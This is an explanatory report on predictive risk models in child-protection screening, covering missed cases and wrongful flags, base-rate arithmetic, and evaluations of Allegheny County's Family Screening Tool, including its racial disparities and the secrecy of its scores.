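# Predictive risk models in youth and child-protection services: missed children, wrongful flags and who answers for them

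## How risk models are used in child protection, and how their errors are counted

A predictive risk model in child protection is a statistical model that uses existing records to estimate how likely a child is to meet a defined outcome, such as removal from home within two years. Staff usually receive the estimate as a score. Agencies use the scores, or have tried to, when deciding which reports of suspected abuse to investigate, which open cases to review again, and which families to offer help before anyone has reported them.

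Child-protection services have used number-based assessment tools for some thirty years, according to *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019). Scoring children from linked government records is newer. A New Zealand team that published a feasibility study in 2012 found no earlier use of the method in any journal, according to Keddell's *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (2016). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a model daily in 2016. Uptake since then has been modest. The news site StateScoop counted only a handful of American state and local agencies with such models. The US government would like more agencies to use them. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the federal Administration for Children and Families, describes the models as more accurate and far less laborious than the manual tools that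 most American agencies use.

Risk ratings, whether from a model or a worker, can be wrong in two ways. A missed case, or false negative, is a child rated low risk who later comes to serious harm. A wrongful flag, or false positive, is a child or family rated high risk who would not have had the predicted outcome. Agencies can count wrongful flags with some difficulty, but missed cases are much harder to count because of how reports move through the system.

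### From the first signal to a decision

Most cases start when someone outside the agency contacts the child-protection service, such as a teacher who notices bruises, a doctor who doubts the explanation for a fracture, or a neighbour who hears something through the wall. Some organisations appoint a liaison officer to advise colleagues on suspected abuse and follow up on warning signs. In England, the police were the most common source of referrals in 2025, at 28%, followed by schools at 21%, according to Social Work Today.

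A model can be used before any of this happens. New Zealand considered scoring every baby at birth and offering preventive services to the highest-scoring families, though it had put the idea aside by the time Keddell wrote. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme uses a model to choose families for prevention services. The reason, according to Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, is that so few children are maltreated in any one year that an untargeted programme must serve a great many families before anyone can detect an effect.

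A call worker or supervisor either screens in a new report, so that the agency will investigate or assess it, or screens it out. According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, a US federal information service, reports are screened out if they give too little information to follow up or describe a situation that does not meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Wisconsin DCF, the state's children's department, closes these cases, and its agencies may refer the family to voluntary support. According to Vermont DCF, a second supervisor in that state reviews every report that the first one screens out.

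American child-protection agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals in 2024, according to federal statistics reported by Child Welfare Monitor (2026). They screened in 2,058,720 of these (Child Welfare League of America [CWLA], 2026), or about 47%. Much of the argument about models concerns this screening step, because the call worker has little time or information, while the agency's computers may already hold years of records about the family. A model used at this step shows a score beside the allegation.

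Screening varies by country. In England, only 6.3% of referrals in 2023–24 ended with no further action, and 30.3% led to an assessment that found the child not to be in need, according to Community Care's *Children's social care case numbers fell last year, show official figures*. English social workers therefore assess many families whom an American agency would have turned away by phone.

After an agency screens in a report, a caseworker visits, checks the child's immediate safety and then assesses the longer-term risk. In Vermont this typically begins within 72 hours. Wisconsin DCF lists four possible results: the agency closes the case, offers voluntary services, keeps the case open with a protective or safety plan, or places the child outside the home. A state can typically claim federal foster-care money only if a judge finds that staying at home is contrary to the child's welfare.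 American agencies investigated or otherwise responded to reports about 3.0 million children in fiscal 2024, and roughly 175,000 children entered foster care in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026).

ACF's list of actual and possible uses for models also includes picking out active investigations for a supervisor to check and monitoring children who remain at home. The harm from a wrongful flag depends heavily on which step the model is used for. At the hotline, it means an investigation the family did not need. If a flag led to removal, a child would lose a safe home.

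### Judgement, checklists and models

A worker relying on unaided judgement reads the allegation, looks up whatever files there is time for, and decides. Eileen Munro's *Predictive analytics in child protection* (2019) cites several studies in which professionals had low agreement on what counts as maltreatment and on which cases warrant investigation or removal.

A points-based checklist gives the worker a fixed set of questions, with points for each answer set in advance by researchers or a panel of professionals. The total puts the family in a risk band. About two thirds of American states use a version of one such tool, Structured Decision Making, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department. The department, which has a stake in the comparison because it runs a predictive model itself, says that checklists leave out relevant factors because workers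 must finish them quickly, that some items are subjective, that people fill them in wrongly, and that hardly any agency has validated its checklist on local families.

A predictive risk model calculates a score from existing records, so the worker does not have to answer any questions. Its builders take several years of past reports and link each one to the records that existed on the day it arrived and to the outcome that followed. A statistical procedure then finds the combination of records that best separates children who had the outcome from those who did not, and the builders test the resulting formula on reports they had held back. *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* (Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, 2024) describes a Danish research model that produces a score from 1 to 10. Its builders fitted it to 120,395 notifications and tested it on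 52,649 others.

Using records automatically removes one source of error, but the records can still leave out important differences. Munro quotes the example of a yes/no box for illicit drug use. A parent who occasionally smokes marijuana once the children are asleep gets the same tick as a parent who injects heroin several times a day, so the formula treats their drug use as the same.

### Proxy outcomes

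No agency has a complete record of harm, so developers train risk models on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that tends to accompany harm. Common choices are a new report to the hotline, a substantiated finding (an investigator's conclusion that abuse occurred) and placement outside the home. Villumsen and colleagues used placement within 120 days of a notification because Danish registers hold no measure of maltreatment, a choice they call debatable. To check it, they compared the scores with other signs of trouble, such as hospital visits for fractures, mental health diagnoses and poor dental health. Children with higher scores had more of each, even among those who were not later placed. This is decent evidence that the score reflects real difficulties in a child's life, but it does not separate maltreatment from other hardship that also harms dental health and school attendance.

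All the common proxies are decisions made by people in or around the child-protection system. Keddell objects to substantiation as a proxy for this reason. New Zealand's agency received 146,657 notifications in one year and substantiated 19,623, or 13%. On the blog Reimagining Social Work, she noted that the share varied from 5% to 48% between local offices. Real differences between districts may explain some of that spread. But in one New Zealand model-building study, cited in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, the local office ranked fourth among fifteen predictors of substantiation even after adjusting for the others. A model fitted to such data will give a child a higher score partly because of which office handled similar children before.

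Bias can also begin earlier, with who gets reported. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* describes a study that compared young detainees' own accounts of their childhoods with court records. Among white youths, 86% reported abuse and 12% had a court record of it. Among African American youths, 83% reported abuse and 19% had a record. A model trained on the court records would treat the two groups as different in risk, even though they reported abuse at nearly the same rate.

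Once a model is in use, a high score can lead to an investigation, which creates a record that raises later scores for the child and for relatives. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports on an independent audit of one child-protection model. Children with a family member who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. The auditors accepted that some of this may be real risk passing between generations. They also found that scores rose as parental education and municipal income fell, which supported an earlier warning that the model would work as a poverty detector.

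### The arithmetic of a threshold

In this invented example, an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 500 involve children who will be seriously harmed. The base rate, meaning the share of all scored children who meet the outcome, is 5%. A model ranks the reports from highest to lowest risk, and the agency has to set a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. It is deciding whether to flag the top 1,000 reports or the top 2,000.

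| | Top 1,000 flagged | Top 2,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed children found | 200 | 300 |
| Missed cases | 300 | 200 |
| Wrongful flags | 800 | 1,700 |
| Sensitivity | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% |
| Precision | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15% |
| Harm rate among the unflagged | 300 ÷ 9,000 = 3.3% | 200 ÷ 8,000 = 2.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of harmed children whom the model flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. Suppose 500 of 10,000 reported children are harmed, and a model flags 1,000 children, 200 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 40% and its precision is 20%. It finds four times as many harmed children as picking 1,000 at random would, but four out of five of its flags are wrong. A low score is only limited reassurance, because 3.3% of the unflagged children are harmed, compared with 5% of all the children.

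Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The lower threshold, which produces 2,000 flags, classifies 8,100 of the 10,000 reports correctly, and the higher one classifies 8,900 correctly. An agency that flagged nobody would be right about 9,500 reports but miss all 500 children.

Moving from 1,000 flags to 2,000 finds 100 more children and wrongly flags 900 more families, or nine families for each child. Someone should prefer 2,000 flags only if they think missing a harmed child is more than nine times as bad as wrongly flagging a family. Going on to investigate all 10,000 would wrongly flag another 39 families for each further child found. The right ratio, which no dataset contains, depends on what happens after a flag, how much an investigation hurts a family that did nothing wrong, and how much the agency can help the children it finds. Staffing can also settle the choice in practice, since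 an agency with only enough investigators for 1,000 visits can't follow up 2,000 flags.

Real models show the same trade-off between missed children and wrongful flags. The first New Zealand model's predictions were correct for 48% of the children in its top tenth of risk and 37% of those in its top two tenths. Those top two tenths contained 44% of all substantiated abuse in the sample, and the other 56% was among children with lower scores. Reports on child-protection models seldom give figures like these. They more often give the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen child who met the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. The Danish model's AUC was about 86%. This measures how well the model ranks children, but not how many flags will be wrong at a particular threshold.

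### Why missed cases go unseen

The table can include the 300 missed children only because the example is invented. A real agency cannot fill in that row, because after it screens out a report, it hears about the child again only if somebody makes a new report, a hospital treats an injury, or the child dies. In England, 22.6% of referrals in 2025 concerned a child already referred within the previous year, but a second referral does not prove that the first decision was wrong, and many harmed children are never referred again. Munro cites an estimate that only 10% of maltreatment cases in England reach the authorities at all.

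Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. It makes a model appear to miss fewer children than it does. Suppose the model flags 200 of 500 harmed children and misses 300, of whom only 120 come back to the agency's attention. The agency will count 320 harmed children and report a sensitivity of 62.5%, when the true figure is 40%. If the agency then refits the model to its own records, it will label the other 180 missed children as safe.

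When a high rating leads to a child's removal, a wrongful flag stays hidden because, as Munro points out, nobody learns whether the child would have come to harm at home.

Even counts of child deaths may be unreliable. CWLA gives 1,773 American child deaths from maltreatment in 2024, down from 1,979 the year before. But Marie Cohen, writing on Child Welfare Monitor, argues from the state-by-state figures that the fall reflects reporting problems and changes in state policy rather than fewer deaths. Deaths are also too rare for most agencies to train or test a model on. Even if each of those children had been referred separately, there would be only about four deaths in every 10,000 referrals.

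Researchers can recover part of the missing row by following children whose cases the agency did not pursue. Villumsen and colleagues looked at Danish notifications that raised no concern at the time but ended in a placement. The model had put 60% of these in its top two tenths of risk. The method is useful but finds only the children whom the authorities eventually noticed.

### Munro's argument and the reply to it

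Munro's paper is the clearest statement of the case against relying on these predictions. She starts from a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, where specificity is the share of non-abusive families whom the tool correctly clears. Both figures are generous. Then she varies the base rate. Among 100 families of whom 10 are abusive, the tool flags 9 of the 10, and it also flags 18 of the other 90. So 27 families get a positive result and 9 of those results are right, a precision of one third. Among 100 families of whom 40 are abusive, it flags 36 correctly and 12 wrongly, and precision rises to three quarters. The tool has not changed. In general form:

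precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

At the 5% base rate of the invented example, Munro's tool would have a precision of about 19%. The invented model, with 2,000 flags, has a precision of 15%. Its specificity is similar (82%), but its sensitivity is much lower (60%). Raising sensitivity by half improves precision only slightly, because the wrongful flags come from the very large group of children who would not have been harmed.

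Munro argues that screening the whole population is much harder than screening families already reported, because the base rate is higher among reported families. She also warns that staff who do not understand base rates will trust a flag far more than they should. She also considered the unreliable records, the weak feedback and the difficulty of challenging an opaque score, and concluded in 2019 that predictive analytics in child protection brought too many new problems to justify its benefits.

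The usual reply is that somebody has to screen the reports anyway. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, in *Ethical Analysis* (2017), a review that they wrote for Allegheny County, accepted that a model will make errors at any threshold. But workers made these decisions before the model existed, with errors of their own, so in their view the ethical questions are "essentially and unavoidably comparative". Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) likewise treat human decision-making as the relevant comparison. (Two of the three, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the Allegheny model under contract and disclose it.)

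This reply seems right about base rates, since a call worker without a model faces the same 5% and Munro's formula applies to human hunches as much as to scores. The reply also needs evidence that the model does better than the worker, and that evidence is favourable but thinner than Dare and Gambrill's confident wording suggests. In a New Zealand study that *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* cites, intake workers' estimates of future harm were 60% accurate and the tool's were 66% accurate. The same article reports a meta-analysis in which statistical tools improved accuracy by around 10%, though in a few studies human judgement was more accurate, especially where decisions were complex. In California, researchers compared the 7% of children whom a model rated riskiest with an equal-sized group from the Structured Decision Making checklist. Of the model's group, 74.9% later went into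 foster care, against 50.3% of the checklist's group.

Foster care placement is a proxy for harm, so a comparison of models and workers that counts only placements misses harm that workers spot but that never leads to one. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this on child-maltreatment screening and found that workers act on elements of risk that a model trained on placement does not capture. Combining placement records with workers' judgements gave better precision on those cases.

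### Deference and override

In most agencies a worker reads the model's score and then decides, so the model and the worker don't compete directly. An override is a worker's decision to depart from what the score, or the rule attached to it, recommends. Deference, which psychologists also call automation bias, means following the score against one's own assessment, or without making one.

Munro expected deference to the score to be worst where staff are most afraid of blame. If a child dies, a worker who followed the score can point to the tool, while one who went against it would struggle to explain why. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* raises the opposite concern, that practitioners may be held responsible for decisions the algorithm partly made.

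Overriding the model more often does not necessarily improve decisions. In the invented example, there are 200 harmed children among the 1,000 flagged reports. A worker who screens out 400 of those reports at random will miss about 80 of the children. A worker who screens out 400 but can judge from the details of the allegation which children are likely to be harmed will miss fewer, and will spare more families an unnecessary investigation. Both have an override rate of 40%. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know what happened to the children in the 400 reports, but the agency mostly stops looking once a report is screened out.

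## Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: what the score predicts and which families it flags

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. In August 2016 its Department of Human Services began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives call screeners a score when someone reports suspected neglect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe it as the first automated predictive risk model to support decisions in child protection. Few similar models have attracted as much research, although the county or the tool's developers produced or commissioned much of it.

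The county already had a Data Warehouse that linked residents' records across child welfare, the jail, the courts, mental-health services and other agencies. Screeners could look up a family there before deciding whether to investigate, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and managers could not tell whether a screener had looked. In 2014 the county invited proposals for a predictive model. It hired a team led by the Auckland health economist Rhema Vaithianathan that included the social-work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Several foundations helped pay for the work, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

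The Allegheny County Department of Human Services justifies the tool partly by pointing out that, without it, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. But the county had no assessment tool before 2016, so these risk levels must come from applying the model to old reports. The figures therefore measure how often screeners and the model disagreed, but don't show which was right.

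### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania state staff sort each report before the county reviews it. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. The rest are called General Protective Services reports. Most of these allege neglect, which can mean anything from poor housing to truancy or a parent's drug use. The county may decide whether to investigate General Protective Services reports, and it investigated 44% of them between 2010 and 2019. The score affects only these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

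After taking the call and checking the names against the Data Warehouse, the screener runs the tool. For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on everyone named in the report, including parents, siblings, other adults in the home and the alleged perpetrator. It does not use race as a predictor. The developers rank the estimates and divide them into twenty equal bands, so a child who scores 20 is among the 5% of referred children with the highest estimated risk. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

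The county also set default decisions for the two ends of the scale. If a household has a score of 18 or more and a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. Only a supervisor can override this. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen the report out, but the screener can choose to investigate without a supervisor's approval. For all other reports, screeners see the number and get no recommendation. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score.

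Showing only a household's highest score has a large effect on who gets flagged. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of referred children by design, but about 24% of reports met the high-risk rule in the developers' tests. A household with four children has four chances to score in that range, and one high score is enough to flag the whole family for investigation.

### Changes between versions

Version 1 combined two models. One predicted removal from home, and the other predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years after the county had screened out a first report. Screeners saw whichever score was higher. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for dropping the second model. Repeated calls might come from a custody dispute, the reporting stage is where Black children are most over-represented, and the second model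 added nothing to the first when the team compared both with hospital records of injuries.

At first, the tool produced a score only if a child in the report already had a county record, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). This left some very young children without a score, because many newborns had no record even when their parents had long histories with the county. At the end of November 2016, the county changed the rule so that a past record for anyone named in the report was enough.

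Version 2 replaced the first version in late 2018. The developers added birth records and the allegations themselves, and removed data on welfare payments and food stamps, along with most of the mental-health and addiction fields. They removed these data because the definitions in the source systems had changed, and they planned to restore the health fields in another form. Family poverty still affects the score, because the predictors include the poverty rate of the family's area and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

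The team also switched to LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little. It kept 126 of the 451 predictors. The team's earlier accuracy figure had been too high because siblings could appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The new model's AUC was 76%.

A third version followed in July 2019. Until that October, the low-risk rule covered only households in which every child was at least 12. The county then lowered the age to seven, so the default of no investigation applied to many more children.

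### Harm, or removal from home

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the score estimates how likely a child is to experience "harm within two years". On another page, it describes the score as predicting future involvement in child welfare. The technical reports and research papers all define the predicted outcome as court-ordered removal within two years. Removal is only a proxy for harm, and a judge's decision also depends on what the caseworker recorded and whether services could have kept the family together.

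Vaithianathan and colleagues tested how well version 2 predicted removal on investigated reports they had held back. The model flagged 23.8% of these reports as high risk. Of the flagged reports, 47.6% led to a child's placement outside the home within two years (the precision), so a little over half of the flags were wrongful by the model's own measure. The model flagged 53.7% of all the reports that led to such a placement (the sensitivity) and missed the other 46%. These figures imply a base rate of about 21%, four times that of the invented example in the previous section, which is why the precision is so much higher. They cover only reports that the county chose to investigate.

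To check the proxy, the developers compared scores with records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Children with a high-risk referral had 1.46 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an abusive injury and 1.73 times the odds for any injury. The odds ratio for cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict, was 1.23 and not statistically significant.

This is useful evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's own habits, but it is weaker once the results are split by race. The odds ratio for abusive injury was only 1.23 for Black children, against 1.60 for other children. For cancer, it was 1.68 among the other children, which was statistically significant and slightly higher than the figure for abusive injury. The developers concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only, but the cancer result suggests that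 some of the association among non-Black children has another source, perhaps differences in how often families use the hospital.

### What the evaluations found

The county commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, both at Stanford University, to measure the tool's effect. They compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, or if somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

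By these definitions, the county correctly chose to investigate about 24 more children each month, out of roughly 1,900 referred. Almost all of those 24 were white. The improvement for Black children faded over time. The county also wrongly screened out about 11 more children a month, though this increase could have been due to chance. Among the 11 screeners who had handled enough calls in both periods, decisions did not become significantly more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince described the overall effect as modest. They could not isolate the effect of the score because they had no comparison group and the county had changed other screening rules when it brought the tool into full use.

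The second evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), added a comparison group of abuse reports that the county must investigate. The share of discretionary reports that the county investigated rose by 2 percentage points. Low-scoring children became less likely to face an investigation, and high-scoring children much more likely. Removals within six months of an investigation fell significantly, while the smaller fall among the mandatory reports was not significant. New reports also fell, except for the highest-risk children, the group the tool was meant to help most.

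The later period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, so about twelve of its seventeen months came after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The evaluators adjusted for time and for changes in the children's characteristics, but it is doubtful that this could account for the pandemic, which may have affected neglect and abuse reports differently.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 93,650 referrals from 2010 to September 2019, which kept the pandemic out of their data. They counted a missed case when the county screened out a report and a child from that household entered foster care within six months. They counted wrongful flags (false positives) in two ways, as investigations with no removal within six months and as investigations that substantiated no allegation. Both counts include unnecessary investigations of families the tool had not flagged. The table gives the shares of discretionary referrals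 in each group.

| Outcome | Children | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then removed from home | White | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Screened out, then removed from home | Black | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, not removed | White | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigated, not removed | Black | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | White | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

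Every rate fell. False positives rose among the mandatory reports over the same period, so a general change in how investigators worked probably does not explain the improvement. The fall in missed cases among Black children is the least certain result. Its p-value was 0.047 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.09 on the more usual two-sided test. Investigations that did not end in removal became more common among the highest-scoring referrals, as expected under a rule that sends more of these families to investigation.

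The main limitation is that the definition of an error leaves out harm to any screened-out child who never came to the agency's attention again. The developers also trained the model to predict removal, so steering screeners towards families with high predicted removal should almost automatically bring investigations and removals into closer agreement. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that investigators never see the score, so the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken. That is a fair reply about mistaken removals, but it does not address harm that never leads to a removal.

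Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the tool, also disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. Their involvement is a good reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the result, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data.

### The claim of 23 percent fewer deaths and near-deaths

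The think tank FREOPP writes that Allegheny's use of the model "has been associated with" a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, but it names no study, years or counts. Later, when discussing deaths and other outcomes, it refers to the "Recognize" framework of the Center for Safe and Stable Futures, again without figures. None of the evaluations described above counted deaths, and Rittenhouse and colleagues say they do not address outcomes beyond the child-protection system.

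The county's reviews show how hard it would be to establish that the tool reduces deaths and near-deaths. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2015) recorded 9 in 2009, 10 in 2010 and 15 in 2011, so the total rose by half in a single year, long before the tool existed. At the 2011 level, a 23% reduction would mean three or four fewer cases a year, about the size of the ordinary random variation in a count of 15. Even if six years at that level were followed by six years at 23% below it, the totals would be 90 and 69, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

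The tool could also help only some of these children. In 2011, eight of the 15 were not known to the county's child welfare agency under the state's review rules, which look back 16 months. Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby* likewise reports that half of the children who died were unknown to the system. If a hotline score can help only children whom someone has already reported, it would have to prevent about half of the cases among them to cut the total by 23%. In 2016, half of the victims were under six months old, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018), and violent acts caused 74% of the near-deaths. Reports that allege this kind of violence generally go straight to investigation without the score.

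Other changes could have lowered the number too. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2022) calls parents' drug use a continuing driver of deaths and near-deaths, and describes its work to connect child welfare with treatment for these parents. It also lists the Hello Baby programme, which had given intensive support to 116 families.

Some evidence links the score to deaths. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.074 per 1,000 in the probability that a child would later die or nearly die, or about 1.4 per 1,000 between the lowest score and the highest. The score therefore has some ability to rank children by danger, but this finding doesn't show that using it saved anyone. The best evidence that a tool of this kind prevents harm is a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that children there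 had fewer hospital stays for injuries when screeners could see a score. The 23% figure for Allegheny remains unsupported.

### The gap between Black and white families

About half of the county's discretionary referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Before the tool, a referral involving a Black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one involving a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared how outcomes for the two groups changed after the tool was introduced in August 2016 and found that this gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. In the highest-scoring group, the gap in investigations shrank by 6 points. The high-risk default seems to account for most of the narrowing, since it applies equally to white and Black families with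 the same high score.

Three things weaken these results. The removal estimate that uses mandatory reports as a comparison is significant only at the 10% level. The screening gap narrowed sharply in the tool's first year and then partly widened again, although the improvement lasted among high-scoring families. And the method assumes that, without the tool, investigation rates for Black and white children would have moved in parallel. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that these rates were already falling just before the tool was introduced, and faster for Black children. If that had continued, the gap would have narrowed even without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend of this kind over a longer period.

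The estimates have also varied. The Associated Press, in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), reported that an unpublished analysis by the developers had found no statistically significant effect on the screening gap. A 2023 version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which the county cites, found a 73% reduction in the removal gap among investigated families. The published version found a 48% reduction across all discretionary referrals. These figures cover different groups, so they need not agree. The second Stanford evaluation found that the gap in opening cases had shrunk by 92% and the gap in removals had disappeared, but the county marks only the first result as statistically significant. Together, the studies make it unlikely that the tool widened the gap in decisions, but how much the tool narrowed it is still uncertain.

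Critics have focused on the tool's flags rather than on workers' decisions. Carnegie Mellon University researchers, whose work the Associated Press reported, calculated that between August 2016 and May 2018 the tool would have flagged 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect as needing a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. A related study estimated that if the tool had made every decision alone, with a comparable overall investigation rate, it would have sent two thirds of Black children to investigation and about half of all other children. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, replied that this was hypothetical because workers can always override the tool. The county also objected that the data were old, but the researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions.

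Both sides can be right, because the score flags Black families more often and the screeners' decisions were less unequal than the flags. It is unclear whether the unequal flags reflect differences in danger to children or differences in record-keeping. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that people with more involvement in public systems will get higher scores than, for example, white middle-class families. Therapy that a family pays for privately does not appear in the county's mental-health data. Dalton said the county was considering adding private insurance records, which would address part of this problem by collecting data on more people.

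### The civil-liberties audit and the question of disability

In 2023 researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights, published an audit of the tool's design. They argued that some of its developers' technical decisions were in effect policy choices. Their examples included the ranking of families into twenty bands, the use of the household's highest score, and predictors that apply to a family permanently.

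According to the developers' documents, version 2 included whether the alleged perpetrator had ever been in the county jail and whether a parent had ever been on juvenile probation. A parent who was on probation at 15 would still have that record counted at 35. The statistical argument for such predictors is that LASSO kept them because they improved the forecast, but accuracy can't settle whether a county should hold a parent's teenage record against them. The screen also shows only a score from 1 to 20, without the probability of placement. In version 2, about 55% of the referrals that scored 20 led to a placement within two years.

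The news agency reported the same year that civil-rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Version 2 considered whether the people named in a report had used behavioural-health services, and how recently. The developers had removed the more detailed diagnosis fields because of the coding problem, not in response to this objection. Past treatment may well help predict removal, but including it may also count against parents who sought help, compared with parents who had the same difficulties and did not.

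### Families cannot see their scores

The county doesn't tell families their scores, and their lawyers can't get them either. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that a judge had once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton objects to telling parents because it might discourage people from seeking services. Noel said he was torn about telling them because the tool is so complex.

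The county's strongest argument is that it uses the score only at the hotline. Investigators do not see it, and courts decide on evidence that both sides can contest. This keeps judges from treating a score of 19 as proof, but it does not help a family who was investigated because of a mistaken record, since the parents have no way to find the mistake. For more than two years, a technical fault also sometimes showed screeners the wrong scores. Anyone can ask the county for the model's weights, but a lawyer cannot use them to check a case without the family's inputs and score.

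Some other counties favored sharing scores with families. Douglas County, Colorado, told the Associated Press that it would do so on request. Larimer County, also in Colorado, was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. One of its managers called withholding them unethical.

### Dare and Gambrill's ethical review

The county says on its public page that Dare and Gambrill's review found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The review appeared in April 2017, before any of the evaluations above, and was based on two papers the developers wrote in 2016. Dare and Gambrill's approval was subject to recommendations for trained staff, tight control over who sees the scores, continuing monitoring and effective services for the families identified. They also said the county must not use the tool as a reason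 to cut child-protection resources.

The review's argument on consent is one of its better parts. A model that scores every baby at birth uses people's records even when there is no sign of trouble, whereas a call to the hotline gives screeners at least some reason to look at records they were already entitled to see. The reviewers acknowledge that the argument depends on the tool using only information that a diligent screener could have found anyway.

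Dare and Gambrill are less convincing on race. They compare the tool with predictive policing, in which police stop young Black men more often, find more offences as a result, and use that data to justify more stops. They think Allegheny differs because a high score leads to a home visit meant to find out the family's real situation and to help. That argument depends on what an investigation is like for a family. Rittenhouse and colleagues' data show that 9.2% of investigated discretionary referrals led to a child's removal within three months. Later versions of the model can be trained on those removals, which makes Allegheny closer to the policing case than they allow.

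The review says that a more accurate tool will produce fewer missed cases and fewer wrongful flags. This holds if the county investigates the same number of families as before, but the review doesn't say where to set the threshold. Most of its proposed safeguards, such as supportive visits and protection from stigma, are for families with high scores. For children wrongly rated as low risk, it offers mainly professional judgement and training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It doesn't propose following up screened-out children to find out how many the county missed.

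They did point to one practice that seemed to help. At the time of the developers' research, staff had to visit the home before deciding on any report involving a child under seven. Screeners became more inclined to screen out Black children when these visits were required, which suggests that better information had reduced the racial gap. But when the county fully adopted the tool in December 2016, it lowered the age limit for the required visits from seven to four. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince later found that the accuracy of screen-out decisions had fallen most for children aged four to six.

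## What child-protection workers do when they see a score

A predictive risk model's effect on missed cases and wrongful flags depends on what workers do with its scores. They may follow a score without weighing anything else, or weigh it alongside the allegation and the family's history. They may override it under a rule that makes them justify doing so, usually to a supervisor. Or they may ignore it. People often confuse these four responses, although they affect errors differently.

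Comparing scores with decisions is not enough to show whether the score influenced workers, because a worker who reads the same records as the model will often agree with it without looking at the score. Researchers have found better evidence in a fault that displayed wrong scores, in trials that hid scores from some teams, and in recordings of what teams said when a score appeared on screen.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

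After Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros in place of a family's records, so screeners saw the wrong score, on a scale of 1 to 20, for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most of those displayed had been right or nearly right. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out those that the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

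The tool changed which of these referrals the county investigated, although the share investigated was about 45% both before and after the launch. Among referrals that, with correct records, scored high enough for a screener to need a supervisor's approval to screen them out, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

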